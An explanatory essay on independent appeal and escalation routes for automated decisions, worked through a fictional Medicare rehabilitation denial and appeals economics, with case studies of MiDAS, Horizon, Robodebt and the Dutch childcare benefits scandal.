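# Independent appeal and escalation routes for contested AI decisions

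## What is an independent appeal against an AI decision?

An independent appeal is a challenge to a decision, heard by someone outside the control of the organisation that made it. Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen heard such challenges long before computers existed. The subject has become pressing again because insurers, employers, schools, public agencies and online platforms now use software to decide, or help staff decide, who gets care, money, work or an account, and they usually rule on the complaints themselves. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, says people should be able to expect a "credible second look", meaning a challenge they can actually bring, an impartial reviewer and a remedy that works.

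The deploying organisation is the body that uses an AI system to make or shape decisions about people, whether it built the system or bought it. An automated decision is one made by software, or by a person relying mainly on the software's output. An outside adjudicator is a person or body that decides the dispute and is not controlled by the deploying organisation or the system's vendor.

### One refusal, four steps

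Ruth, an invented patient, is 82 and has broken her hip. She is insured through a private plan within Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Her surgeon asks the insurer to pay for 30 days of rehabilitation in a nursing home. The insurer uses a program to compare her with past patients. The program predicts that she will manage at home with visits from a physiotherapist, and the insurer refuses to pay for the stay.

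It matters that the insurer refused a new request. Had it approved the stay and then cut it short, a prompt appeal would have skipped the insurer's own review and gone straight to an outside body, under the procedure in CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the federal agency that runs Medicare.)

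The first person who can help Ruth is a nurse or doctor working for the insurer. That reviewer sees the program's prediction beside Ruth's medical notes and can replace the program's output with a different decision, which is called an override. Ruth does not have to ask for an override and may never learn that it happened. A nurse who is unsure can instead pass the file to a senior doctor. This is called escalation, which means moving a case to someone with more expertise or authority, whether or not the affected person asked. Everyone involved still answers to the insurer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a private Medicare insurer must employ a medical director, who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of both first decisions and internal reviews.

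In *Arguing with AI* (2026), Diakopoulos draws on work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman to argue that staff can properly override a system only if they have access to the reasons behind its output and the authority to act on those reasons. A pending lawsuit against the insurer Humana concerns that authority. According to Becker's, in *Humana used AI tool from UnitedHealth to deny Medicare Advantage claims*, the plaintiffs allege that Humana aimed to keep stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities within 1% of the length estimated by a program called nH Predict. If the allegation is true, Humana's reviewers had very little room to disagree with the program. UnitedHealth, which owns nH Predict and faces a similar suit, told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool to determine coverage.

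Nobody overrides the refusal, so Ruth asks the insurer to look again. This is her first appeal. An appeal is a request, from the affected person or someone acting for them, to change a decision already made. The insurer's second look is an internal review, and would still be one if the insurer hired and directed another company to do it. The human intervention that European data protection law requires for some automated decisions also comes from the deploying organisation. The reviewing doctor can see everything the insurer holds, plus whatever Ruth and her surgeon send in, and can reverse the refusal completely. Whether the doctor can also see how the program reached its prediction may depend on the insurer's contract with the vendor. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed public submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework and found internal review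 described as practical because the organisation that runs the system is likely to be in the best position to undo what the system did. The submissions did not agree on who should manage reviews.

The insurer normally has 30 days to decide a request like Ruth's, or 72 hours if it is urgent, according to the *Medicare Health Plan Reconsideration Procedures Manual* (2026) from C2C Innovative Solutions, the company that hears the next stage. If the insurer upholds any part of the refusal or misses the deadline, it must send the file to C2C. Ruth's case then reaches the third step by escalation, without her having to do anything.

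C2C has been the outside adjudicator for such cases since 1 May 2026, under a contract with CMS. Its physicians decide *de novo* whether care is medically necessary, without deferring to the earlier refusals. They work only from a written file, with no hearing in person or by telephone. The insurer assembles the file, which contains its notices, its doctors' opinions, the criteria it applied, Ruth's medical records and her arguments. Ruth can send further documents straight to C2C. The manual's list of case material includes any other records the insurer keeps of its first decision, but it has no separate entry for a software prediction, so C2C's physician might never learn that a program contributed to the refusal.

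If C2C rules in Ruth's favour, the insurer must authorise the stay within 72 hours in an urgent case, or within 14 days in an ordinary one. C2C reports insurers that do not confirm they have complied. But the ruling applies only to Ruth's case and does not change the program, so the next person with her profile may get the same refusal.

A court is the last stage, after two further federal stages. Only the patient's side can start the first of those two. The government appoints and pays the judge. Either the patient's side or the insurer may go to court if the sum in dispute is large enough, according to CMS's *Federal District Court Review*.

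The judge will probably not decide the medical question again. Under the equivalent rule for Medicare drug plans, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the court must accept the government's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Courts can, however, make a company produce documents. On 9 March 2026, a federal magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of material in the lawsuit over nH Predict, granting at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Unlike Ruth's appeal, that case was a lawsuit against the company, which the families of two dead patients filed in 2023.

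### Explanation and recourse

At any of these steps, the insurer might offer Ruth something that resembles an appeal but isn't one, such as an explanation of why the decision came out as it did. The program may, for example, have given weight to how well she walked before the fall and to the husband it has listed at home. Diakopoulos distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which cites a norm, such as a plan rule that reserves nursing-home care for people who need skilled treatment every day. Ruth can dispute either one, because the facts may be wrong or a different rule may be the one that should govern her case.

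Recourse tells the patient what to change to get a better result next time. For example, a new request might succeed if a physiotherapist first recorded that she cannot climb stairs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contesting, which aims at a past one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) adds that recourse takes the original decision to be correct, whereas someone who contests it presumes that it may be wrong. Advice about the next request is little use to a patient who needs the bed this week, and it leaves the first refusal in place.

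Recourse and appeal also require different information. A common way to explain a model's output is with a counterfactual, which states how the output would change if an input were different. A useful counterfactual for recourse concerns something the person can change, but Huang and Grote point out that for an appeal it often concerns something the person cannot change and the organisation should not have considered, such as race. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can withhold those that would support an appeal.

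Even a full explanation will seldom win the appeal. Suppose it turns out that the program would have predicted a quicker recovery had Ruth been frailer. That is absurd, and it suggests a fault. But Freiesleben and colleagues show that conflicts of this kind, between a standard explanation and common sense, establish only that the model goes wrong somewhere among cases similar to hers. It may still be right about Ruth. They identify three kinds of evidence that do give grounds for reversal:

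- Incorrect data that would change the result once corrected. The husband at home died last spring.
- Evidence that the system left out and that overrules its prediction, such as the surgeon's note about an infected wound.
- Disagreement between models. If several equally well-supported models give different answers about Ruth, the insurer has no good reason to hold her to the unfavourable one.

Ruth can produce the death certificate and the surgeon's note herself, but she would need help from someone with access to the data to show that rival models give conflicting results. The absurd explanation still has some value to her. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision. A sign that the program treats frailty backwards could reasonably earn her a review, though she might then lose it.

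### Five tests of independence

A reviewer's independence has several parts, so it is better to ask five separate questions about it. Who appoints the adjudicator? Who pays? Who controls the case record, meaning the inputs, outputs, rules, system version and human actions that produced the decision? Does the adjudicator decide afresh or defer to the earlier decision? Is the ruling binding, meaning the deploying organisation has a legal or contractual duty to carry it out?

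A body can do well on some of these and badly on others. *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn*, a 2008 US Supreme Court decision published by FindLaw, shows how, although it did not involve AI. The insurer MetLife both judged and paid claims under a disability plan for employees of the retailer Sears. The Court held that this double role is a conflict of interest and that judges must weigh it, but it declined to have judges decide such claims afresh where the plan gives the insurer discretion. Wanda Glenn, the employee, won because of the conflict together with other problems. MetLife had encouraged her to tell the Social Security Administration that she could do no work, had taken most of the resulting back payment, and had then found her fit for a desk job. It had also failed to give its own experts all the medical reports.

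| Test | Insurer's internal review | C2C | Federal court, in a case like Glenn's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The insurer | A federal agency | The government |
| Who pays? | The insurer | A federal agency | The government |
| Who controls the case record? | The insurer | The insurer, though the patient can add to it | Largely the insurer, whose record the judge reviews |
| Afresh or deferential? | Afresh | Afresh | Deferential, if the plan gives the insurer discretion |
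| Does the ruling bind? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So the judge has the most secure position of the three but starts from the insurer's answer. C2C's weak point is the case record, though its rules partly make up for this. The insurer has to show that its refusal was right, and C2C reads missing information in the patient's favour. But C2C does not overturn a refusal merely because the file is incomplete, so its rules stop short of a default decision, which is a ruling for the complainant made because the deploying organisation did not supply the material needed for review. The rules also help only with gaps that a reviewer can notice, and a missing prediction score is less conspicuous than a missing X-ray.

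That gap may do little harm in Ruth's case, because a physician can judge from her notes whether she needs the bed without knowing what the program predicted. But someone reviewing a job applicant's rank has much less information if the record leaves out the program that assigned it.

### Vendor, buyer and operator

So far, Ruth's insurer has represented the whole of the other side, but three organisations may be involved: the vendor that builds and supplies the system, the buyer that acquires it for use in its own decisions, and the operator that runs it on individual cases. At UnitedHealth, the vendor and the buyer belong to the same corporate group, because its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict. Humana used a competitor's tool, according to the complaint against it. An insurer can also hire a contractor to handle requests day to day, although under the Code of Federal Regulations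 the insurer remains responsible for the contractor's compliance. There may also be a second buyer, the employer that chooses an insurer for its workers. The Supreme Court observed in *Glenn* that such an employer may care more about low rates than about accurate handling of claims.

This division makes it easier for each organisation to blame another. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real disputes over AI and found that denying responsibility was one of six recurring responses from the challenged organisations. They picked well-documented, mostly prominent disputes, so the study cannot show how common such denials are in ordinary ones. They advise challengers to map the supply chain early.

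The same advice applies to anyone judging whether a reviewer is independent. Suppose Ruth's insurer sends its disputes to a medical review firm that it has no stake in, but that the vendor's parent company owns. The firm is independent of the insurer but still has a reason to protect the program. Conversely, a university group with no ties to the vendor might depend on the insurer's research grants. Even C2C depends on CMS, which pays it, contracts with the insurers, and writes coverage rules that C2C has to apply. That dependence isn't a problem when Ruth says that her insurer misjudged her hip, but it would be if she complained that the CMS rules themselves let insurers rely too heavily on predictions.

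## Why not let the deploying organisation judge its own system?

Lawyers have long held that no one should be a judge in their own cause. A famous English statement of the rule comes from *Dr Bonham's Case* of 1610. London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence, and the law gave the College half of such fines. The chief justice, Edward Coke, objected that the same people could not be both judges and parties. His objection was to the arrangement, so he did not need to show that they were dishonest.

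Ruth's insurer is in a similar position when it reviews its own refusal, because it keeps whatever it does not pay out. But US law applies the rule narrowly. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law review article about automated decisions by public agencies, Citron explains that courts presume hearing officers to be impartial and usually disqualify them only for a personal connection, such as a financial stake. In *Glenn*, insurers kept such decisions despite having a financial stake. So the old rule does not settle who should hear Ruth's appeal. The stronger arguments concern what an organisation loses by reversing itself and how its reviewers treat a computer's answer.

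### What a reversal costs

If the insurer reverses its refusal, it has to pay for 30 days in a nursing home. Public agencies have no shareholders, but they also buy software to save money. Citron reports that Texas expected an automated benefits system to let it cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years, and that Florida cut staff in the department responsible for benefits by 43% after automating. (Both states used programs that applied coded rules, not systems that learn from data.) An agency that has cut these workers has fewer people to reconsider its refusals, and rehiring them would undo the saving.

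Software also makes it more expensive for an organisation to admit a mistake. A clerk's mistake may affect one file, but a fault in a program affects everyone whose case meets the same condition. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 5,000 people $1,000 each. Paying the one person who complains costs $1,000, but admitting that the program is faulty could cost $5 million. The organisation saves the most money by paying the complainant, calling the case exceptional and leaving the program alone. An internal review could therefore treat every complainant generously and still leave the fault unfixed.

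Citron argues that, for the public, the same multiplication is a reason to investigate. US courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, to decide how much procedure an agency owes someone. They weigh the person's interest and the errors that extra procedure would prevent against the government's interests, including cost. A claimant who wants an expert to examine the program will probably fail this test, because the expert costs more than the claim is worth. Citron objects that the test suits recurring costs. When the Supreme Court refused full hearings to nine suspended school students in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), it was worried about the cost of holding them in every later suspension. An expert has to find a coding error only once, and every later claimant benefits from the correction at almost no extra cost. If the expert costs 50,000 dollars and each wrong refusal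 costs someone 1,000, the expense is far too high for a single case but is recovered by the fiftieth. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* likewise argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run.

That calculation justifies hiring the expert only for someone who counts a wrongly refused payment as a loss. An organisation that keeps the money it refuses to pay has no such reason to hire one.

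### Reviewers who trust the output

Even internal reviewers who have nothing to gain from a refusal may uphold a bad one because a computer produced it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence. Citron describes benefits programs in Colorado, California and Texas that produced large numbers of wrong decisions even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised them. In Texas, a 2007 review found wrong food stamp determinations in four of six test cases. Six cases is a very small sample, and workers may also approve bad decisions because they are busy, so these failures don't show how much trust in the computer contributed. Citron also cites research in which people relied on automated decisions even when they suspected the system was malfunctioning.

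Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm, and concluded that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. Green also concluded that reviewing decisions afterwards leaves the burden on those already harmed. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of the errors in a risk score, while judges often override risk scores and do it badly. These findings suggest that the problem is not only blind obedience but also that reviewers have trouble telling which outputs to reject.

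Working conditions make this harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green telling the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. The research in Green's article ends in 2022, before organisations could easily attach a fluent, machine-written argument to each recommendation. Such an argument might make reviewers defer more or give them something specific to check.

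Moving the appeal outside the organisation does not remove automation bias. A financial stake disqualifies a hearing officer but a general faith in computers does not, so Citron warns that the guarantee of an impartial reviewer may be illusory. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) makes a similar point about courts, whose review of automated benefits decisions had limited value because of the psychological pull of a computer's answer. Missing records of how the programs reached their decisions made challenges even harder. An outside adjudicator has no financial stake in the refusal, but this independence makes little difference to the result without evidence about the system and the skill to use it.

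### Shavell's model of appeals

Legal systems let the losing side start an appeal instead of having higher courts choose which decisions to check. The reason, Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, is that losers often know something about the mistake. Ruth, for example, knows that her husband is dead, whatever the insurer's records show. An appeal uses that knowledge and limits the reviewer's work to the decisions that people contest.

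In the model, a person appeals if the chance of winning times the gain exceeds the cost of appealing. Suppose a successful appeal is worth 1,000 dollars and bringing one costs 200 dollars, including the value of the person's time and effort. The reviewer makes mistakes, but people the organisation wrongly refused win 80% of the time, and those it rightly refused win 10% of the time.

- For someone wrongly refused, an appeal is worth 0.80 × 1,000 = 800 dollars. That is more than 200, so this person appeals.
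- For someone rightly refused, it is worth 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 dollars. That is less than 200, so this person does not.

The reviewer hears only from people with a real grievance, without having to look for them. If a more deferential reviewer takes over and wrongly refused people win only 15% of the time, an appeal is then worth 150 dollars to them. That is less than it costs, so nobody appeals. The organisation can truthfully report that no one challenged its decisions, which makes its system look accurate.

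The table applies these figures to 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. It also shows what happens if appealing becomes cheaper.

| Reviewer | Cost of appealing | Who appeals | Appeals | Refusals overturned | Wrong refusals left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 200 | Wrongly refused people | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Careful | 50 | Everyone | 1,000 | 170, of which 90 were correct | 20 |
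| Deferential | 200 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Deferential | 120 | Wrongly refused people | 100 | 15 | 85 |

The overturn rate does not measure how often the system is wrong. The organisation wrongly refuses 10% of these people in all three cases, yet its overturn rate is 80% with a careful reviewer and a cost of 200, 17% with the same reviewer and a cost of 50, and 15% with a deferential reviewer and a cost of 120.

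Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) explains how to adjust the price of an appeal. If appeals are so cheap that everyone appeals, a fee can deter the people whom the organisation rightly refused. If they are too expensive for anyone, a subsidy can bring back those it wrongly refused. With the deferential reviewer, an 80-dollar subsidy brings back the wrongly refused, but 85 of those 100 people still lose, so cheaper appeals help little when the reviewer rarely disagrees with the system.

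An absence of appeals can also be a good sign. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006), a decision-maker who can predict which decisions people will challenge stays close enough to the right answer to avoid a challenge, so no one appeals. But Shavell calls the appeals process "valueless" if the person hearing the appeal wants the same outcomes as the person who made the decision. Then no one appeals because no one would win. Someone would have to check a sample of refusals that nobody appealed to find out which explanation applies to an organisation that receives no appeals.

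#### What the model takes for granted

Above all, the example assumes that people know whether the organisation wronged them. Suppose instead that they know only that one refusal in ten is a mistake. Each person's chance of winning before the careful reviewer is 17% (one-tenth of 80% plus nine-tenths of 10%). An appeal is worth 170 dollars but costs 200, so nobody appeals, even though the reviewer is good. This problem is serious for automated decisions because the person may not know that a program was involved or what information it used. Citron found that agencies' automated notices often did little to explain decisions, and argues that poor notice discourages some people from asking for a hearing.

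In the example, everyone also has the same stake and finds it equally hard to appeal. Appealing may take far more effort for an 82-year-old with a broken hip than for a healthy person with a lawyer in the family. The sorting works badly if the people whom a system wrongs most often also find it hardest to appeal.

Finally, Shavell assumes that the reviewer decides each case on its record and infers nothing from the appeal itself. Otherwise, a reviewer who knew that only wronged people appeal could grant every appeal unread, and everyone would appeal once they learned of this. Edward Schwartz criticised this assumption. Shavell replied that the civil procedure teachers he had asked thought it unseemly for a judge to treat the appeal itself as a reason for a ruling.

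### Appeals and audits

Inspectors could instead test the system directly, sparing individuals the trouble of contesting its decisions. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that recent US proposals mostly take this approach, regulating systems as a whole and in advance. They also want individuals to have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

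Shavell's 2006 article provides an economic argument for having both appeals and audits. An auditor who samples decisions has to spend effort on correct ones too, because the auditor does not know beforehand which are wrong, while a wronged person may already know. But where only the claimant can appeal, as with benefit claims, no one challenges mistakes in the claimant's favour. Audits can find those mistakes, as well as wrongful refusals that the people affected never recognise.

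Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether they rest on precise rules or looser standards, and by whether they emphasise procedure or also establish substantive rights. The second distinction helps in judging an insurer's complaints process, because an insurer could offer a form, a deadline and a named reviewer, and still leave that reviewer free to uphold any decision the program produced.

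### Whether people accept the answer

A correct decision may still leave people convinced that the organisation had no right to make it. Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found in his work on procedural justice that people more readily accept even an unfavourable decision if they have had a say, the decision-maker seems neutral and respectful, and they can follow the explanation. A company can provide most of this itself, but it is difficult for it to seem neutral when it stands to save money by saying no.

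But acceptance is not evidence that a decision was right. Abiri also describes research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, whose respondents considered policies more legitimate if they had a legal form, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. The effect extended to online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. An internal appeal that looks like a court might therefore persuade people to accept refusals they ought to contest. Abiri warns against appeals that are only for show, and proposes that private organisations pair a separate internal appeals unit with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator whose jurisdiction the organisation cannot remove.

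### What internal review does better

Abiri's proposal sensibly keeps the internal stage. Private Medicare insurers overturn a high share of the refusals that patients ask them to reconsider, so a reviewer with a stake in the outcome does not always uphold the refusal. Internal review can also be quick. Ruth's insurer has the file and can correct the entry about her husband in minutes, while an outside physician has to wait for the file and then read it. Sending every clerical error outside would waste money and delay the harder cases.

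Insiders also know the system. Andy Bardwell, a systems analyst in Denver, told Citron that even if Colorado had published its benefits program's code, deciphering it would have been slow and expensive. The people who maintain a program can look up how it treated a particular case, but the nurse or doctor reviewing Ruth's refusal is unlikely to be one of them.

The best argument for internal review is that the organisation, unlike C2C, can repair the program or have its vendor do so. But the organisation may be slow to act. Colorado's program imposed unlawful income limits on women with breast or cervical cancer who were entitled to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to Citron, the state took two years to correct the rule, despite newspaper reports about it. Citron also mentions an army major whom airport officials pulled aside and questioned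 more than 15 times because of a terrorist watch list. The major had repeatedly filed claims with the agency in charge of screening.

### First but not last

These strengths and weaknesses suggest a compromise in which the organisation reviews its decision first and an outside adjudicator makes the final ruling. Shavell's 2006 article considers a version of this with several levels of appeal, and finds that the highest level influences all those below it. An internal reviewer who expects the adjudicator to reverse a bad decision has a reason not to make one. The adjudicator can therefore improve decisions even in cases it never hears.

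Each extra stage of appeal weakens the outside adjudicator's influence on the first decision. Suppose an insurer owes a patient 1,000 dollars and would like to pay less. The outside adjudicator would award the full sum, but going there costs the patient 200. An internal reviewer who shares the insurer's preferences can therefore offer 800, because the patient would gain nothing by going further. Reaching that reviewer costs the patient another 100, so the insurer can offer 700 at the start. If the patient could go straight to the outside adjudicator, the insurer would have to offer 800. The compulsory internal stage costs the patient 100 dollars even though no one files an appeal.

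Ruth either gets the bed or doesn't, so her insurer cannot reduce its offer in this way. But it can still count on some patients giving up at each step. Putting internal review first but not last is therefore a good arrangement only if the internal stage is short and patients can easily move on to outside review. Medicare achieves much of this by forwarding upheld refusals automatically. In the example, forwarding would remove the patient's 200-dollar cost of going outside. The internal reviewer would then have to offer the full 1,000, and the insurer could not start below 900.

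Another possibility is to let people skip the internal stage, as Medicare patients can if their insurer cuts short a stay it had approved. Shavell (2010) recommends a similar choice in the courts, where people who appeal could ask for a cheaper preliminary review or go directly to a full appeal. The appeals court would conduct that preliminary review, so the proposal is not a defence of self-review. But its reasoning also applies to internal review, because people who can choose a cheaper step will often take it to save money. Someone contesting a simple factual error might well prefer to start with the insurer.

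An outside appeal body could also make people inside the organisation careless, if they assume that someone else will catch their mistakes. Shavell's analysis suggests countering this with a heavier penalty for being reversed. When decision-makers cannot predict who will appeal, that penalty brings their decisions closer to what the appeal body would decide. An insurer that only has to pay what it already owed loses little by refusing first. The pressure to decide correctly also weakens if the outside body can decline cases, because the organisation then has to worry only about the appeals that body would hear.

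## What has gone wrong where no outsider could correct the system?

Public bodies in Michigan, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have used software to help demand money from large numbers of people who did not owe it, or who owed far less. All four places had independent courts or tribunals, but in each the demands continued for nearly two years or longer. Michigan's unemployment agency announced its accusations in ways many people never noticed. Britain's Post Office controlled the evidence about its own accounting system. An Australian department kept losing before a tribunal but continued its demands. The highest Dutch administrative court agreed with the tax authority.

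Only the Dutch authority used machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from past data, and it did so to choose whom to check. The other systems followed rules that people had written.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan began running MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared the earnings people reported when claiming unemployment benefits with the wages their employers reported. Claimants reported by the week and employers by the quarter, so the agency often spread the quarterly figure evenly across all 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer would report $6,000, which averages about $460 a week, so she would seem to have hidden $460 in each of the seven weeks when she truthfully reported earning nothing.

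A mismatch like this is a reason to ask her a question. MiDAS sent the question and, in many cases, also decided the outcome. According to claimants who later sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the system put a multiple-choice questionnaire in the person's online benefits account, which many people had stopped checking once they found work. If no answer came within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back, add a penalty of up to four times their value, and collect the money from wages and tax refunds. A federal appeals court allowed the case to go ahead in 2019.

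An accused person could appeal to an administrative law judge outside the agency, normally within 30 days. But the claimants alleged that the letters announcing the findings often went to old addresses. Someone who learned of the accusation when the state took her tax refund had probably missed the deadline. Shavell's model of appeals cannot work if wronged people do not know about the decisions against them.

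The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, four months after claimants and a trade union brought a federal lawsuit. It then rechecked its old decisions. Associated Press (2017) reported that a review made public in December 2016 found 93% of the computer-only findings were wrong. The review was separate from the work of the state's Auditor General, although the state had also released at least five critical audits of the agency since 2011. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state should now recheck every fraud finding without waiting to be pushed. By August 2017 the agency had rechecked about 40,000 computer-only findings and reversed 85% of them.

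Errors were also common when staff were involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) rechecked cases that the computer had flagged as suspicious and staff had played some part in deciding. Of the first 14,454, it reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, nearly 5,000 cases, the original decision had relied on averaged wages, an assumption that staff let through although weekly pay records could have tested it. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the agency was reviewing its own decisions. Still, it rechecked whole batches of decisions, not just the ones that people appealed, so these figures are closer to true error rates than an overturn rate would be.

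In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built and the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, recorded their sales on it and regularly had to declare that the cash in the branch matched Horizon's figure. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office made subpostmasters pay these shortfalls and prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting. A subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall had to sign off the accounts to go on trading, and her signature on a figure she knew to be wrong could then be used as evidence of false accounting.

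About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted in the Post Office Horizon scandal, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Others lost money but were never taken to court. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who had to repay small sums, went to prison or died before they received compensation. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some senior people at the Post Office had known about bugs in the older version of Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to the report as quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025).

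A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall could ring the Post Office's helpline or argue with its investigators. Companies in England and Wales can bring their own criminal prosecutions, so the Post Office both claimed the missing money and decided whether to charge her. In 2012 it brought in outside forensic accountants, Second Sight, but it controlled their access to documents and ended their contract in 2015 after they criticised it.

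#### The presumption that computers work

A criminal court is about as independent as an adjudicator can be, but it relies on the evidence in front of it, and English law made this a particular problem. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement impractical and of little use, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

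It is sensible to presume that a computer worked correctly when the evidence is a shop's till receipt that nobody disputes. But in the Horizon cases, defendants needed evidence of bugs to displace that presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of bugs. A judge could order them to disclose material, but a defendant had to know what to ask for.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. It suggested exempting routine material, such as text messages and digital photographs, from any change. Some exemption like this is necessary, because making prosecutors prove the reliability of every phone would bring back the burden that the Law Commission complained about. But where software generates the accusation, as Horizon did, it is hard to see why the accused should have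 to find the fault first.

#### What ended it

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. They had litigation funding, a computer expert and access to Fujitsu's log of known errors. A person on trial alone could not count on having any of these. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office had agreed to pay £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants about £12 million. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

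In *We apologise unreservedly*, Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, concedes on its behalf that it "did not listen to postmasters". That is true, but the legal system had also given it very little reason to listen.

### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Department of Human Services made the same mistake as Michigan, but averaged income over a longer period. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it divided people's yearly income from tax records by 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Anyone who had worked for only part of the year could wrongly appear to have underreported their income. The department told people to disprove the supposed debt with payslips, sometimes years old, and otherwise relied on the average. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government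 had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Unlike Michigan's claimants, many of these people knew about the debts. They could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was separate from the department and could decide their cases afresh. According to The New Daily (2023), Terry Carney, who worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the department could not enforce such debts, because averaging was too weak as evidence and claimants had no duty to supply payslips to disprove it. Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that at least 220 rulings at the tribunal's first level went against Robodebt.

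The department lost each of these cases and went on raising debts in the same way. It could do so because a first-level ruling bound it only in the case at hand and the hearings were private. An appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the argument public. Carney says that the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but it never appealed one of these. It also didn't tell all the tribunal's members about the earlier rulings, so a member hearing the two-hundredth case might have thought the issue was new. The royal commission that later investigated concluded that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to The Canberra Times.

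The rulings did not reach some of the people in the department who most needed them either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read a significant 2017 decision against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Carney testified that he lost his tribunal post after ruling against the government five times, according to The New Daily (2024). That does not establish why he lost it, but a government that appoints the members of a tribunal and also appears before it will always be suspected of removing members who rule against it.

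Conceding individual debts cost the department much less than giving up averaging would have. The 220 successful appeals amount to about one for every 2,000 people it pursued. The department took the same approach in court, where it ended one test case by reducing the debt to zero and nearly ended a second, brought by Deanna Amato, in the same way. Amato's case continued only because the government would not pay interest on the money it had already taken. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had no legal basis, and the scheme collapsed soon afterwards.

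The Australian Government has since acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court did. It has accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, including several meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was still calling in March 2026 for a law on how the public service uses automated decision-making.

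### The Dutch court that agreed with the tax authority

The Dutch tax authority paid parents advances towards childcare costs and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to them. For part of this checking, it used a risk model trained on past applications to flag new ones that were likely to be wrong. The model's inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the flagged applications. The authority then ruined families by demanding back the whole year's benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid all of that year's childcare costs. This "all-or-nothing" rule was a reading of the law that officials applied, not a software output, and it harmed tens of thousands of parents.

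Parents could object to the authority, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court in these disputes. From 2011 to October 2019 that court accepted the all-or-nothing approach. It examined its own conduct with unusual frankness in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases", Raad van State, 2021). Between 2008 and 2020 it ruled on 1,591 such appeals, about 1,000 of them against decisions to cut a benefit to zero.

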